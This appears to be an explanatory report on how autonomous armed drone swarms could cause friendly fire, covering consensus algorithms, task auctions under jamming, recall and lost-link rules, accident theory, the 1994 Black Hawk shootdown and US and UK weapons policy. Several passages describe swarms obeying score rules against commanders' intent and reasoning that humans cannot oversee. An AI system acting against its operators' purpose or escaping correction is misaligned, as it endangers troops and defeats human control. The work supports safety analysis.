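How much harm one faulty drone does depends on whether it keeps updating its estimate. Suppose 100 drones use this rule to agree on where the friendly front line runs, and one starts with a position that is wrong by 500 metres. If it follows the rule like the others, the average is off by only 5 metres. But if a software fault stops it from updating its estimate while it keeps transmitting, all the others gradually move to its value, and the whole swarm is off by 500 metres. Two such drones with different values would prevent agreement altogether.

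Delay causes a different failure. A drone whose estimate is too high keeps lowering it until its neighbours' reports show that it has reached the average. If those reports are old, it has already gone too far, and it then overcorrects in the other direction. In a swarm of *n* drones that are all linked to one another, the gap *d* between one drone's estimate and the average follows

$$\frac{dd(t)}{dt} = -n\,d(t-\tau)$$

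where τ is the delay in seconds. Beyond a certain delay, each swing is larger than the one before. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, found the limit for general networks:

$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records which drones are linked. When every drone is linked to every other, λ<sub>max</sub> equals the number of drones, *n*. The limit is then about 0.16 seconds for 10 drones and 0.016 seconds for 100. A swarm that agrees smoothly in a test with 10 drones could therefore become unstable with 100 drones running the same software.

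These figures depend on strong assumptions. The links are two-way, do not change and all have the same delay. Each drone compares its neighbours' old estimates with its own estimate from the same past moment, and updates continuously rather than in steps. The drones also use unit gain, so a difference of one unit from a single neighbour changes a drone's estimate at one unit per second. Real swarms break most of these assumptions, so the figures cannot be used to predict when a particular swarm would fail.

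Engineers can also raise the delay limit. If each drone divides its correction by *n*, the limit becomes about 1.6 seconds for a swarm of any size, but a swarm of 100 then takes 100 times as long to agree. Removing links also raises the limit but slows agreement. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the example of 20 nodes in a ring, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, for which the limit works out at 0.25 seconds. With all 20 linked to one another, the limit would be 0.08 seconds, but the ring may take about 40 times as long to agree. They advise against hubs, or nodes with very many links, because these make a network fragile to delay. Before the mission, the designer therefore has to choose between fast agreement and tolerance of delay without knowing how much delay the enemy's jamming will add.

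### Auctions and split networks

Many designs use an auction to divide up targets, because drones cannot settle on an average of two targets. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), now a standard method. Each drone scores the available tasks, for instance by how quickly it could reach them, and lists the ones it would do best. It then exchanges bids with its neighbours, and the highest bid for each task wins. A drone that loses a task also drops every later task on its list, because it scored those assuming it would fly to the lost one first. The drones repeat the listing and bidding until no two of them claim the same task.

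Suppose drone A scores 9 for attacking a northern tank and 6 for a southern one, while drone B scores 8 and 7. Each can attack only once. Both bid for the northern tank, A wins with the higher score, and B takes the southern one. If jamming cuts their link before they exchange bids, each drone sees only its own bid and wins the northern tank, so both attack it and neither attacks the southern one. *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this failure with four drones, one of which goes to another's target because their communication failed.

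*CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of limited radio range in a simulation of ten rescue drones with 30 deliveries to make before fixed deadlines. CBBA completed 82 percent of the deliveries on average when all the drones were in contact, and 59 percent when their radios reached only 250 metres. Another algorithm, which reworks the whole plan to fit in as many tasks as possible, did best with full contact, at 90 percent, and worst with short-range radios, at 25 percent. The test was harsh because in these runs the drones negotiated only once, before moving, when most were already out of range of one another. A swarm that takes off from a single field could at least agree on its first plan on the ground.

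An algorithm's performance over good links is a poor guide to its performance under jamming. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* compares six auctions and finds that auctions that perform alike over perfect links can degrade differently as the links get worse.

Allowing the drones to renegotiate in flight raised CBBA's score to 71 percent but made the assignments unstable. As groups met and parted, tasks changed hands a median of 660 times per run, against 19 for Liu and Zhang's algorithm. (The CBBA count is somewhat inflated, because a drone that loses one task also releases all the later ones.) Their algorithm, which completed 79 percent, favours tasks near a drone's starting area and locks a task once a drone is on its final approach. In an armed swarm, that lock should stop other drones from taking over a target in the last few seconds, but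 it must not stop a recall.

Sending more messages can make coordination worse. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) points out that when all drones broadcast at once, they congest the network and lose messages, which delays agreement. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies CBBA's traffic as a potential bottleneck in large swarms. If every drone sends one message to every other, 10 drones produce 90 deliveries and 100 produce 9,900. Ukrainian swarms have run into overloaded networks in practice.

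An auction can also make misidentification more dangerous. Choi and colleagues showed that CBBA reaches an assignment without conflicts even when the drones have inconsistent information about the situation. But the algorithm settles only who gets each task, and leaves the inconsistent information as it was. Suppose 50 drones each examine a friendly vehicle, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of labelling it hostile. The drones that recognise it don't bid, so a single mistaken drone wins the "target" unopposed. The chance that at least one of them is mistaken is

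$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

An error rate of 2 percent per drone leads to a 64 percent chance that the swarm attacks a friend. Having the drones vote on each identification before the auction would largely prevent this, unless they share the same error.

After a split, the two halves may also have different records of where friendly units are. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that limited communication leads to conflicting assignments because each machine optimises its plan using different information. If a friendly company moves two kilometres along a road and only the northern half of the swarm receives the report, the southern half will keep protecting the company's old position and treat the new one as clear of friendly units.

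When the halves meet again, they should adopt the newer report. If they followed the consensus rule and averaged the two positions, they would protect a stretch of road a kilometre from the company. Liu and Zhang's drones use version numbers to keep old information from replacing new. This solves the problem once contact resumes, but not while the swarm is divided.

Designers could instead allow a group to attack only if it contains more than half of the swarm. At most one group can meet that condition, so two groups cannot attack using different maps. However, the majority group may be the one with the old map, and an enemy can stop the attack by splitting the swarm into three equal parts.

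### A recall order, relay by relay

Suppose the brigade recalls 50 drones, and the order reaches each of them through three relays that each pass it on with probability 0.9. The probability that a given drone receives it is

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

On average, 13 or 14 of the 50 drones miss the order. The rest must still interpret it and act on it correctly. If each of those two steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, overall reliability falls to about 66 percent.

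Repeating the order helps a great deal if the attempts fail independently. A drone misses three transmissions in a row with probability (1 − 0.729)³, or about 2 percent, so on average one of the 50 drones carries on. Even one is dangerous if it is heading for friendly infantry. If failures are also independent between drones, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one drone misses all three transmissions. The brigade would have to send the order seven times to bring that chance below 1 percent.

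When a jammer is active, message losses are no longer independent. Nayak and colleagues tested algorithms under several models of radio failure, including the Bernoulli and Gilbert-Elliott models. In the Bernoulli model, every message has the same chance of arriving, whatever happened to the one before. In the Gilbert-Elliott model, the link switches between a good state and a bad one, which can produce long runs of failures. A jammer that stays on for a minute resembles a long bad state. If it puts 27 percent of the drones out of reach, seven transmissions in ten seconds all fail to reach those 13 or 14 drones, which still miss the recall.

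Drones can all miss the same order, just as they can share an error. If all 50 drones depend on the same three relays, a single transmission reaches either all of them or none. It reaches none 27 percent of the time, and the whole swarm attacks.

Repeating an order also takes time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in five seconds. If it is 80 metres from its target when the brigade sends a recall, an order that gets through five seconds later is too late to stop it.

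Commanders can avoid relying on a recall by making permission to attack expire unless it is renewed. If renewal is required every 30 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second that loses contact can travel at most 600 metres before its permission runs out. A lost message then ends the drone's attack rather than letting it continue. Expiry also works in a fragmented swarm, where, as Liu and Zhang observe, a general order to pause cannot reach groups that are out of contact. The drawback is that the enemy can stop the attack by jamming the renewals.

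### What a drone does when it loses contact

A drone whose permission has expired still carries its warhead and needs a rule for where to go. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) expect that a core concern will be how armed drones behave after losing contact with the swarm or its leader, but they do not compare the possible rules. The comparison below is therefore based on reasoning about how each rule would work, not on accident data.

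| Lost-link rule | Harm it can do to friendly forces | What would reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Armed drones fly towards friendly troops, perhaps unable to answer IFF queries. Air defences may shoot at them, or spare enemy drones that follow them in. | A return corridor that the air defenders know about; a fuse that disarms on the way |
| Loiter | Drones circle over ground that friendly troops may enter, while their reports of friendly positions go out of date. | A short time limit; fresh approval before any attack |
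| Land | Live warheads lie where friendly troops may walk, and the enemy may capture the drone and its codes. | Landing sites away from planned routes; automatic disarming and erasure of codes |
| Continue | The attack goes ahead after a recall, using old information. | Strict limits on time and area |
| Self-destruct | The blast and debris may hit troops below, and a brief dropout may destroy drones that those troops were counting on. | A delay before detonation; a designated area for it |

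No single rule for what a drone should do when it loses radio contact is safest everywhere. Deep in enemy territory, continuing the attack puts few friendly troops at risk, while returning could endanger more of them by bringing the warheads back toward them. Near the front line, continuing is probably the worst choice. A rule that changes with the drone's location would make sense, but it relies on satellite navigation, which the enemy may be spoofing while jamming the radio.

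A combined rule might be best. The drone could wait briefly at the edge of the target area in case the link recovers, then fly to an empty field and disarm. If it can still communicate with its neighbours, it could also check whether any of them has received an order. Whatever the rule, a jammer is likely to trigger it in many drones at once. If the rule sends drones home, 50 unidentified drones may arrive together and overwhelm an air defence crew that could handle one, and an enemy who has learned the rule can trigger their return deliberately.

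### Orders obeyed to the letter

Even an order that arrives in time can fail if the software doesn't implement what the commander meant. "Cease attack" could mean that the drones should accept no new targets, or that drones already diving should pull up. If the brigade wants diving drones to pull up but the programmers assumed the order only ruled out new targets, some drones will follow their programming and still hit the tanks and the infantry beside them. Similarly, an order to spare the vehicles at a bridge may be entered in the software as a protected circle on the map. If the vehicles drive out of the circle, they lose their protection, even though the swarm still avoids attacking the bridge.

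People usually fill such gaps using what they know of the commander's purpose, and armies that practise mission command rely on this. Software has only its rules and scores, and small choices in how these are written can greatly change what a drone does. A programmer can write a boundary around friendly troops as a ban, or as a penalty that lowers the score of any target beyond it. The two may behave identically in most tests. But if the boundary is a penalty that subtracts 8 points, a drone that would not cross it for a target worth 5 points will cross once the software adds 4 points because the target is about to escape.

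Liu and Zhang's rescue algorithm normally penalises distant tasks to keep drones in their own areas, but lifts the penalty when an unattended task nears its deadline. Without this exception and the priority that goes with it, the drones completed about 4 percent fewer tasks. When the researchers made the software treat tasks as urgent 1,500 seconds before the deadline instead of 700, the division into areas began to break down and completions fell from about 80 to 74 percent. In a rescue, the result is some extra flying and a few late deliveries. If an armed swarm used the same scoring to keep its drones away from friendly troops, an urgent target could draw them into the area where those troops are, even with the software working as specified.

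### Group behaviour that no single drone's rules reveal

Sometimes every drone follows a sensible rule and the group still does something nobody wanted. In Liu and Zhang's simulation, for example, tasks changed hands hundreds of times as each drone gave way to a higher bid. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated a formation of vehicles using a controller that was stable by a comfortable margin for a single vehicle. That margin shrank in formation, and when one vehicle began to also use its position relative to one more member of the group, the formation became unstable, even though that vehicle now had more information.

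Hälterlein, drawing on complex systems science, writes that the behaviour of such a group cannot simply be predicted from its past behaviour. This is too pessimistic for groups that follow simple rules, since the delay limit predicts when they will fail. The claim is more convincing for software that learns its tactics through millions of simulated battles, because engineers have no short set of rules to analyse. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm's "reasoning" may be alien to humans, which would make it hard to oversee an attack in progress or to establish afterwards what went wrong.

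Simple rules can also start to conflict when a swarm grows past a certain size. Suppose drones patrol in a line along a two-kilometre sector, with friendly troops at either end. One rule keeps neighbouring drones at least 50 metres apart to avoid collisions, and another keeps every drone inside the sector. Forty drones need 1,950 metres, so they fit. Fifty need 2,450 metres, so the swarm has to break at least one rule. If the programmers gave collision avoidance priority, the outermost drones move out of the sector and over the friendly troops. Testers would not find this fault by examining a single drone or by flying a swarm of 40.

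## Accident theory and military doctrine

If two sensible rules conflict and send fifty drones over their own troops, investigators will find no broken part. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems produce such accidents because of how they are designed, and that careful operators can make them rarer but cannot rule them out. Armies guard against friendly fire with boundaries, codes and habits of command, but they developed these for people, who decide more slowly than a swarm.

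### Perrow's two conditions

Perrow's theory applies to systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that each step triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A nuclear power station meets both conditions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department may take a term to reach another, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple, since the link between a burst dam and a flooded valley is obvious.

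*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as the textbook case in accident theory. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed its position. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

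Perrow also argued that whoever runs such a system faces a dilemma. Tight coupling calls for central control, because people must respond at once and according to a plan, but complexity calls for local control, because only those close to the trouble can work out what is happening. A swarm's designers face this dilemma when they choose between one controlling computer and drones that decide among themselves.

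Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since a system that has had no accident may not have run for long enough to have one. It also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a commander can't use it to estimate whether a swarm will hit its own side once in ten missions or once in ten thousand.

### The reply from aircraft carriers

In the 1980s a research group at Berkeley studied organisations that had avoided the frequent disasters Perrow's theory predicted. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described one of them, the American aircraft carrier, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Jets take off and land about a minute apart on a deck that also holds fuel and bombs, and much of the crew is new each year. Several people watch every landing. The crew trains constantly, and even the most junior sailor may halt flight operations on seeing a danger.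 Senior officers make the decisions in quiet periods, but in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem takes over. Carrier crews seem to escape Perrow's dilemma by switching between central and local control.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that the record of near misses fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile launch from Cuba because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The two schools are less opposed than they sound, because a carrier crew has some slack when it can wave off a landing jet and let it circle.

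Many of the practices that keep an aircraft carrier safe would be difficult to reproduce in a swarm. Several drones could watch one target, as several sailors watch one landing, but drones running the same software may all miss the same thing. Sailors also learn from near misses, which would be harder with single-use drones because they destroy much of the evidence when they attack. The right of even a junior sailor to halt operations would be easier to copy. An army could give every platoon a radio code that stops nearby attacks, though an enemy who captured a code could also use it.

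Some features of a swarm tighten the coupling, and designers can loosen most of them at a price:

| Feature | How it tightens coupling | Possible safeguard | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks timed to land together | Nobody can learn from the first strike before the last | Attack in waves, with a pause after the first | The enemy scatters |
| A shared target list | One wrong entry reaches every drone in seconds | Hold each entry until a second kind of sensor confirms it | Real targets may escape |
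| Automatic replacement of lost drones | The swarm keeps attacking a wrong target until it succeeds | Limit the number of drones sent at one object | Well-defended targets survive |
| The same response to jamming | All the drones change course at once | Give groups different delays and meeting points | The swarm is harder to reassemble |

A limit on the total number of attacks may be the most worthwhile safeguard. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, whatever the cause. Similarly, if scouts counted 12 enemy tanks and the swarm has already declared 30 vehicles hostile, something has probably gone wrong, and the swarm could pause even if the cause is unknown. But safeguards also add complexity. The relief valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Pausing a swarm leaves armed drones circling.

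### How much damage one failure can do

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, builds on Perrow but asks the more practical question of how much harm a weapon could do if it started attacking the wrong things before someone stopped it. Scharre calls this the weapon's damage potential, which depends on the warhead, the number of shots, the area the weapon can reach, the speed of its attacks and the delay before a person can correct it.

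The report compares weapons that could all use the same device to home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the homing device mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy is more likely than the HARM to come across a friendly radar, though it can still hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking friendly radars until its missiles ran out. A swarm of single-use drones combines these dangers, since it can make as many strikes as it has drones.

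The failure rate alone can therefore mislead. Let *p* be the probability that targeting goes wrong on a mission, *r* the number of attacks per second and *t* the number of seconds before somebody stops them. As long as the ammunition lasts, the expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is

$$E = p \times r \times t$$

A crew that approves every attack, picks a wrong target on one mission in 50 and stops after one wrongful attack averages 0.02 wrongful attacks per mission. A swarm that goes wrong on only one mission in 500, but attacks every three seconds and takes 90 seconds to stop, makes 30 wrongful attacks when it fails. It averages 0.06 per mission, three times the crew's average, although it fails a tenth as often. If the operator could stop it in 15 seconds, its average would fall to 0.01, half the crew's. These figures are invented, but they show why an army that buys better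 recognition software and neglects the stop order may be spending its money badly.

Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which a shared error turns many weapons on friendly forces at once. He argues that thousands of soldiers would hardly ever make the same mistake in the same way, because people differ. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* cites the speed of such an accident as a self-interested reason for armed forces to keep people in the chain of decision.

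Scharre's comparison favors human control most where it assumes that the person notices the first mistake. An operator prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite conflicting evidence, might approve the next ten. People can also fail together. In 1994, two pilots, the crew of a radar plane and the planners of an entire operation all contributed to the same error.

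### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, American, British, French and Turkish forces kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. On the morning of 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives through this no-fly zone when two US Air Force F-15 fighters arrived to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft. An AWACS radar plane was overhead to direct the aircraft. The fighters shot down both helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board.

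Scott Snook, an army officer and scholar of organisations, reconstructed the morning in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The written orders said fighters must sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered. The helicopter crews had long gone in before the sweep because they had to visit a base inside the zone, and the schedule the F-15 pilots carried did not list the helicopter flight.

The helicopters' IFF equipment worked but was sending the wrong code. The operation used one code outside the zone and another inside it, and the helicopter crews had been using the outside code everywhere for years. The F-15s' query therefore got no valid reply. The lead pilot briefly saw a friendly reply on a second, encrypted system, but then got no further reply.

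The crews could not talk to each other either. The helicopters were still on the frequency for flights heading to the zone, while the F-15s were on the one for flights inside it. The F-15s also used a frequency-hopping radio mode that the helicopters could not receive.

The AWACS crew might still have realized that the unknown contacts were the Black Hawks. The controller responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone had spoken to the helicopters, while the controller responsible for the zone itself was talking to the fighters. Nobody handed the helicopters over from the first to the second, and their symbols came and went on the screens as they landed or flew behind mountains. When the lead F-15 pilot reported an unknown contact, the controller first answered that there was nothing there and later that there was a radar return. Nobody on the AWACS told the pilots about the Black Hawks.

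The lead pilot then flew past to look at the helicopters. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them resemble the Hind, a Soviet-built helicopter that Iraq flew. The leader announced two Hinds. The wingman also made a pass and radioed "tally two", meaning he had seen two helicopters, but the leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds. Each pilot fired a missile about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

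Snook calls his explanation practical drift. Planners write strict rules for a situation in which every unit depends on every other. On most days the units hardly interact, so each adopts shortcuts that suit its own work, and nothing bad happens. Each also assumes that the others still follow the rules. When the units do come to depend on one another, the operation changes from loosely coupled to tightly coupled without anyone noticing, and their shortcuts conflict.

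A single accident, explained after the event, cannot show how often drift causes friendly fire. The pilots also plainly misidentified the helicopters, so "nothing broke" is true of the equipment but understates the human error. The Air Force court-martialled one AWACS officer, and the court acquitted him. Still, blaming individuals would leave the next crew with the same mismatched codes, radios and schedules.

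Software doesn't invent shortcuts, as the people in this incident did when they were bored or busy, but the soldiers around a swarm do. One battalion may keep loading last week's codes, another may lower the confidence threshold after missing a few targets, and a third may switch off its transponders at night. The swarm then applies the written rules exactly to people who no longer follow them. A pilot who knew the area might have remembered that army helicopters tended to arrive early, but a drone could account for this only if someone had entered it. Programs from different companies could also repeat the misunderstanding over "tally two" if one sends a message meaning "object seen" and another treats it as "target confirmed".

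### Lines on the map

Soldiers prevent friendly fire mainly by agreeing beforehand on where, when and at what each unit may fire. These agreements, called control measures, work well when headquarters can redraw a boundary before anyone acts on the old one.

A boundary separates the areas of neighbouring units, and neither may fire across it without permission. Further forward, a fire support coordination line marks where aircraft and artillery can attack with fewer checks, because friendly troops should not be beyond it. An infantry company might cross this line at 10:00 to seize an empty hill. If its commander reports the move at 10:02, the battalion confirms it at 10:05, and the brigade's new line reaches the swarm at 10:08, the swarm will treat the hill as enemy ground for eight minutes. A careful staff moves the line before troops advance, but troops who see an empty hill sometimes advance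 without waiting for the change.

An artillery battery could be using the same outdated map, but it would normally clear each fire mission with a headquarters, where somebody might have heard the company's report. If the swarm starts an attack every ten seconds, it makes 48 such decisions in eight minutes without asking anyone. The rate at which it makes decisions may matter more for friendly fire than its flight speed.

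Weapons control status sets how sure a unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. The system comes from air defence and has three settings. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it fires only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything it has not identified as friendly. A friendly vehicle that cannot answer an IFF query should be safe under "tight" but is in great danger under "free". If a brigade sets a swarm to "free" and then learns that an allied patrol is lost in the area, it will order "tight", but the order can fail to reach some drones, as a recall can. An expiry time on "free" would help here too, because the drones would then revert to "tight", provided the programmers have defined how much evidence counts as identification.

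Airspace corridors are lanes in which friendly aircraft may fly at set heights and times without drawing fire from their own side. A swarm can undo this arrangement by changing its route. If it detects a jammer ahead, it may replan in a second and return through a neighbouring corridor that is closed or that helicopters are using, while the staff may need ten minutes to warn every air defence crew. Delay can be as dangerous. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second needs about 17 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, but against a headwind of 8 metres per second it needs about 28, and by then the corridor may have closed.

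The handover between units may be the weakest point, as it was aboard the AWACS. When a swarm chases tanks from one brigade's area into another's, the first brigade can still send it orders but lacks up-to-date positions for its neighbour's troops. The second brigade knows where its troops are but may lack the codes to command the swarm. If both give orders, the drones need a rule for which to obey, and if each assumes that the other is in charge, neither stops the drones. Requiring the swarm to halt at the boundary until the new commander accepts it would prevent this confusion, but would let the tanks get away.

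A more general remedy is to widen the protected area as the map ages. If friendly troops can move at speed *v* and the last update is *a* minutes old, the swarm should stay at least *v* × *a* from their last reported positions. For vehicles moving at 40 kilometres an hour and a map eight minutes old, that is 5.3 kilometres, which may rule out most targets near a front line. Updates every minute would cut the distance to an eighth, so more frequent reports from the troops would increase the swarm's usefulness more than faster drones would.

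### Mission command without a subordinate

Many armies already accept that orders go out of date. Under mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the means. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge so that the division can cross may abandon it if the division has crossed somewhere else.

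The argument for commanding swarms this way is that no operator can steer 100 drones one by one, and an enemy will jam the control signals of anyone who tries. A commander could instead give the swarm a goal, an area, a time limit and a list of prohibitions, then let it work out how to achieve the goal. Armies do the same with junior officers, who also make mistakes. Unlike officers, drones with the same software will interpret an order consistently, and engineers can rehearse the order thousands of times beforehand.

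The objection is that mission command does more than save radio traffic. The US Army's 2019 manual on the subject, ADP 6-0, lists mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles. Subordinates can use their freedom because they trained with the commander, know what the order left unsaid and can recognise when following it would defeat its purpose. In the tank mission, the brigade may want the tanks destroyed only to keep a road open. If their crews abandon them and friendly engineers climb aboard to tow them off the road, a lieutenant would hold fire, but a swarm that earns points for destroyed tanks would attack.

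Language models weaken this objection, since they can work with a written statement of purpose and would probably interpret the engineers example correctly if someone described the scene. But a small drone would have to recognise the scene from a few seconds of video, perhaps without a link to a large computer. Commanders may also find it hard to trust drones. A commander gives a lieutenant more freedom after seeing months of good judgement, but a software update can change every drone's behaviour overnight, and the old version's record may no longer apply.

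For now, a limited form of mission command seems defensible. The swarm could choose its routes, its search patterns and how to divide the work, while a person decides whether the purpose of the attack is still valid. This would preserve most of the reduction in radio traffic, because the person would only have to confirm the purpose occasionally.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy includes rules that address some of these concerns. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements". Scharre quotes the 2012 version's definition of the term, which covers damage to anyone or anything the operators did not intend to target, and so includes friendly fire.

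The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. The government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. A commander who sends a swarm into a defined area for half an hour could satisfy the rule without seeing any of its targets.

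The testing rules are stricter. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and it must end any attack that exceeds its limits or refer it back to an operator. Interfaces must show what the weapon is doing and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI also require that operators be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Congressional Research Service adds that a change in how the weapon operates, including one made through machine learning, requires new testing. That requirement could cover the in-field learning that Swarm Forge officials want, depending on whether adjusting a threshold counts as a change.

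Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy sit on both panels. But some swarms may be exempt. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no such approval if it is not meant to work autonomously in any mode, so a swarm that hunts a group of tanks chosen by an operator might never be reviewed. Supervised weapons that defend drones against vehicles, missiles or other drones are also exempt, although telling friendly drones from hostile ones is among the harder identification tasks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

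Outsiders can hardly judge how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. Congress gets more information because the Pentagon must report to it every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons and notify it of waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

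### A revision under way

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

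As of early December, three months after the deadline, the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days but need not tell the public. The 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent describes it, does not mention the directive.

A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that weakening the safeguards would risk friendly fire. Gallego (2026) added that if an American swarm killed soldiers or civilians of a host country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an accident. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk. The letter contains no evidence that any enemy has such a plan, but the incentive exists, and spoofing a hastily tested swarm could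 be cheaper than attacking a base.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that would write the existing review into statute. The bill would also require ways for people to intervene and end an attack, records of how the software selected targets, and central collection of information on failures and near misses. This last requirement is the closest to what high-reliability researchers would recommend. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and the combined bill's prospects were uncertain that summer. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

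British policy is similar in wording to American policy but organised differently. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the attack or by setting limits before launch, so the requirement is about as flexible as the American standard. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, also requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for their AI.

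Britain has also ratified the treaty that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful, whereas the United States has not and makes such checks under its own policy. But a legal review offers little protection against friendly fire, because an army that kills its own soldiers by mistake does not usually break the law of war. A swarm could pass the review and still endanger the troops beside it. In Britain, ordinary safety rules and testing would have to catch that danger.

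## Simulations of swarms and of AI commanders

Simulation is the cheapest way to look for friendly fire, because a computer can simulate a swarm thousands of times without wrecking a drone. But a simulated swarm can fail only in ways that its programmers made possible. If the program labels friendly objects for every drone, no number of runs will show a drone mistaking a friend for an enemy.

### How many drones it takes to win

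*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of three missions to work out how large a swarm needs to be. The missions are a battle between two swarms, an underwater search, and a chase after scattering targets. Most of the team works at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university.

In the battle, a red swarm flies at a base and a blue swarm comes out to meet it. Each drone fires at the nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill falls smoothly with distance. At every time step, the computer calculates each drone's chance of surviving and draws a random number to decide its fate:

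$$P(\text{survives the step}) = \prod_{n}\left(1-\phi_n\,\Delta t\right)$$

Here Δt is the length of the step, φ<sub>n</sub> is the rate at which enemy *n* kills the drone, and the product covers all the enemies firing at it.

Few people would have guessed the outcome of one simulation run from its rules. Forty attackers destroyed all 40 defenders and the base, although both sides had identical weapons. The attackers' only advantage was that they steered around the defenders, which flew straight for the middle of the attacking swarm.

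Clark and colleagues found that they could combine the number of attackers with both sides' weapons into one figure, the effective size of the attacking swarm:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx 5\,e^{-1.8\,R_d/R_a}\;N_a\left(\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_d}\right)^{0.6}$$

*N<sub>a</sub>* is the number of attackers, *R* is weapon range and λ is rate of fire, with subscripts *a* for attackers and *d* for defenders. By their rule of thumb, the defenders win once they number about twice *N*<sub>eff</sub>. In their example, a planner faces 50 attackers and can choose between two drones. One matches the attackers' weapons, and the other fires twice as fast but has only two-thirds the range. By the formula, the planner needs about 83 of the matching drones or 99 of the fast-firing ones.

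When the defenders' weapon range drops below a critical distance, the effective size of the attacking swarm jumps by a factor of 10 to 100, probably because the attackers can then steer around the defenders and stay out of reach. Adding defenders changes the outcome more gradually. On the curve that Clark and colleagues fitted, about a fifth of the attackers still survive when the defenders number twice *N*<sub>eff</sub>, so a careful planner would want more defenders than that.

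Friendly fire cannot happen in this battle, because the survival formula includes only enemies and every drone identifies them without error. Including friendly fire might change the advice to add more drones. Suppose 100 defenders face 50 attackers, and each defender is equally likely to meet any other drone. If each defender classifies 2 percent of friends and 90 percent of enemies as hostile, as in the earlier example, about 4 percent of its attacks are on friends. With 200 defenders, the share rises to about 8 percent, because each defender meets twice as many friends for every enemy.

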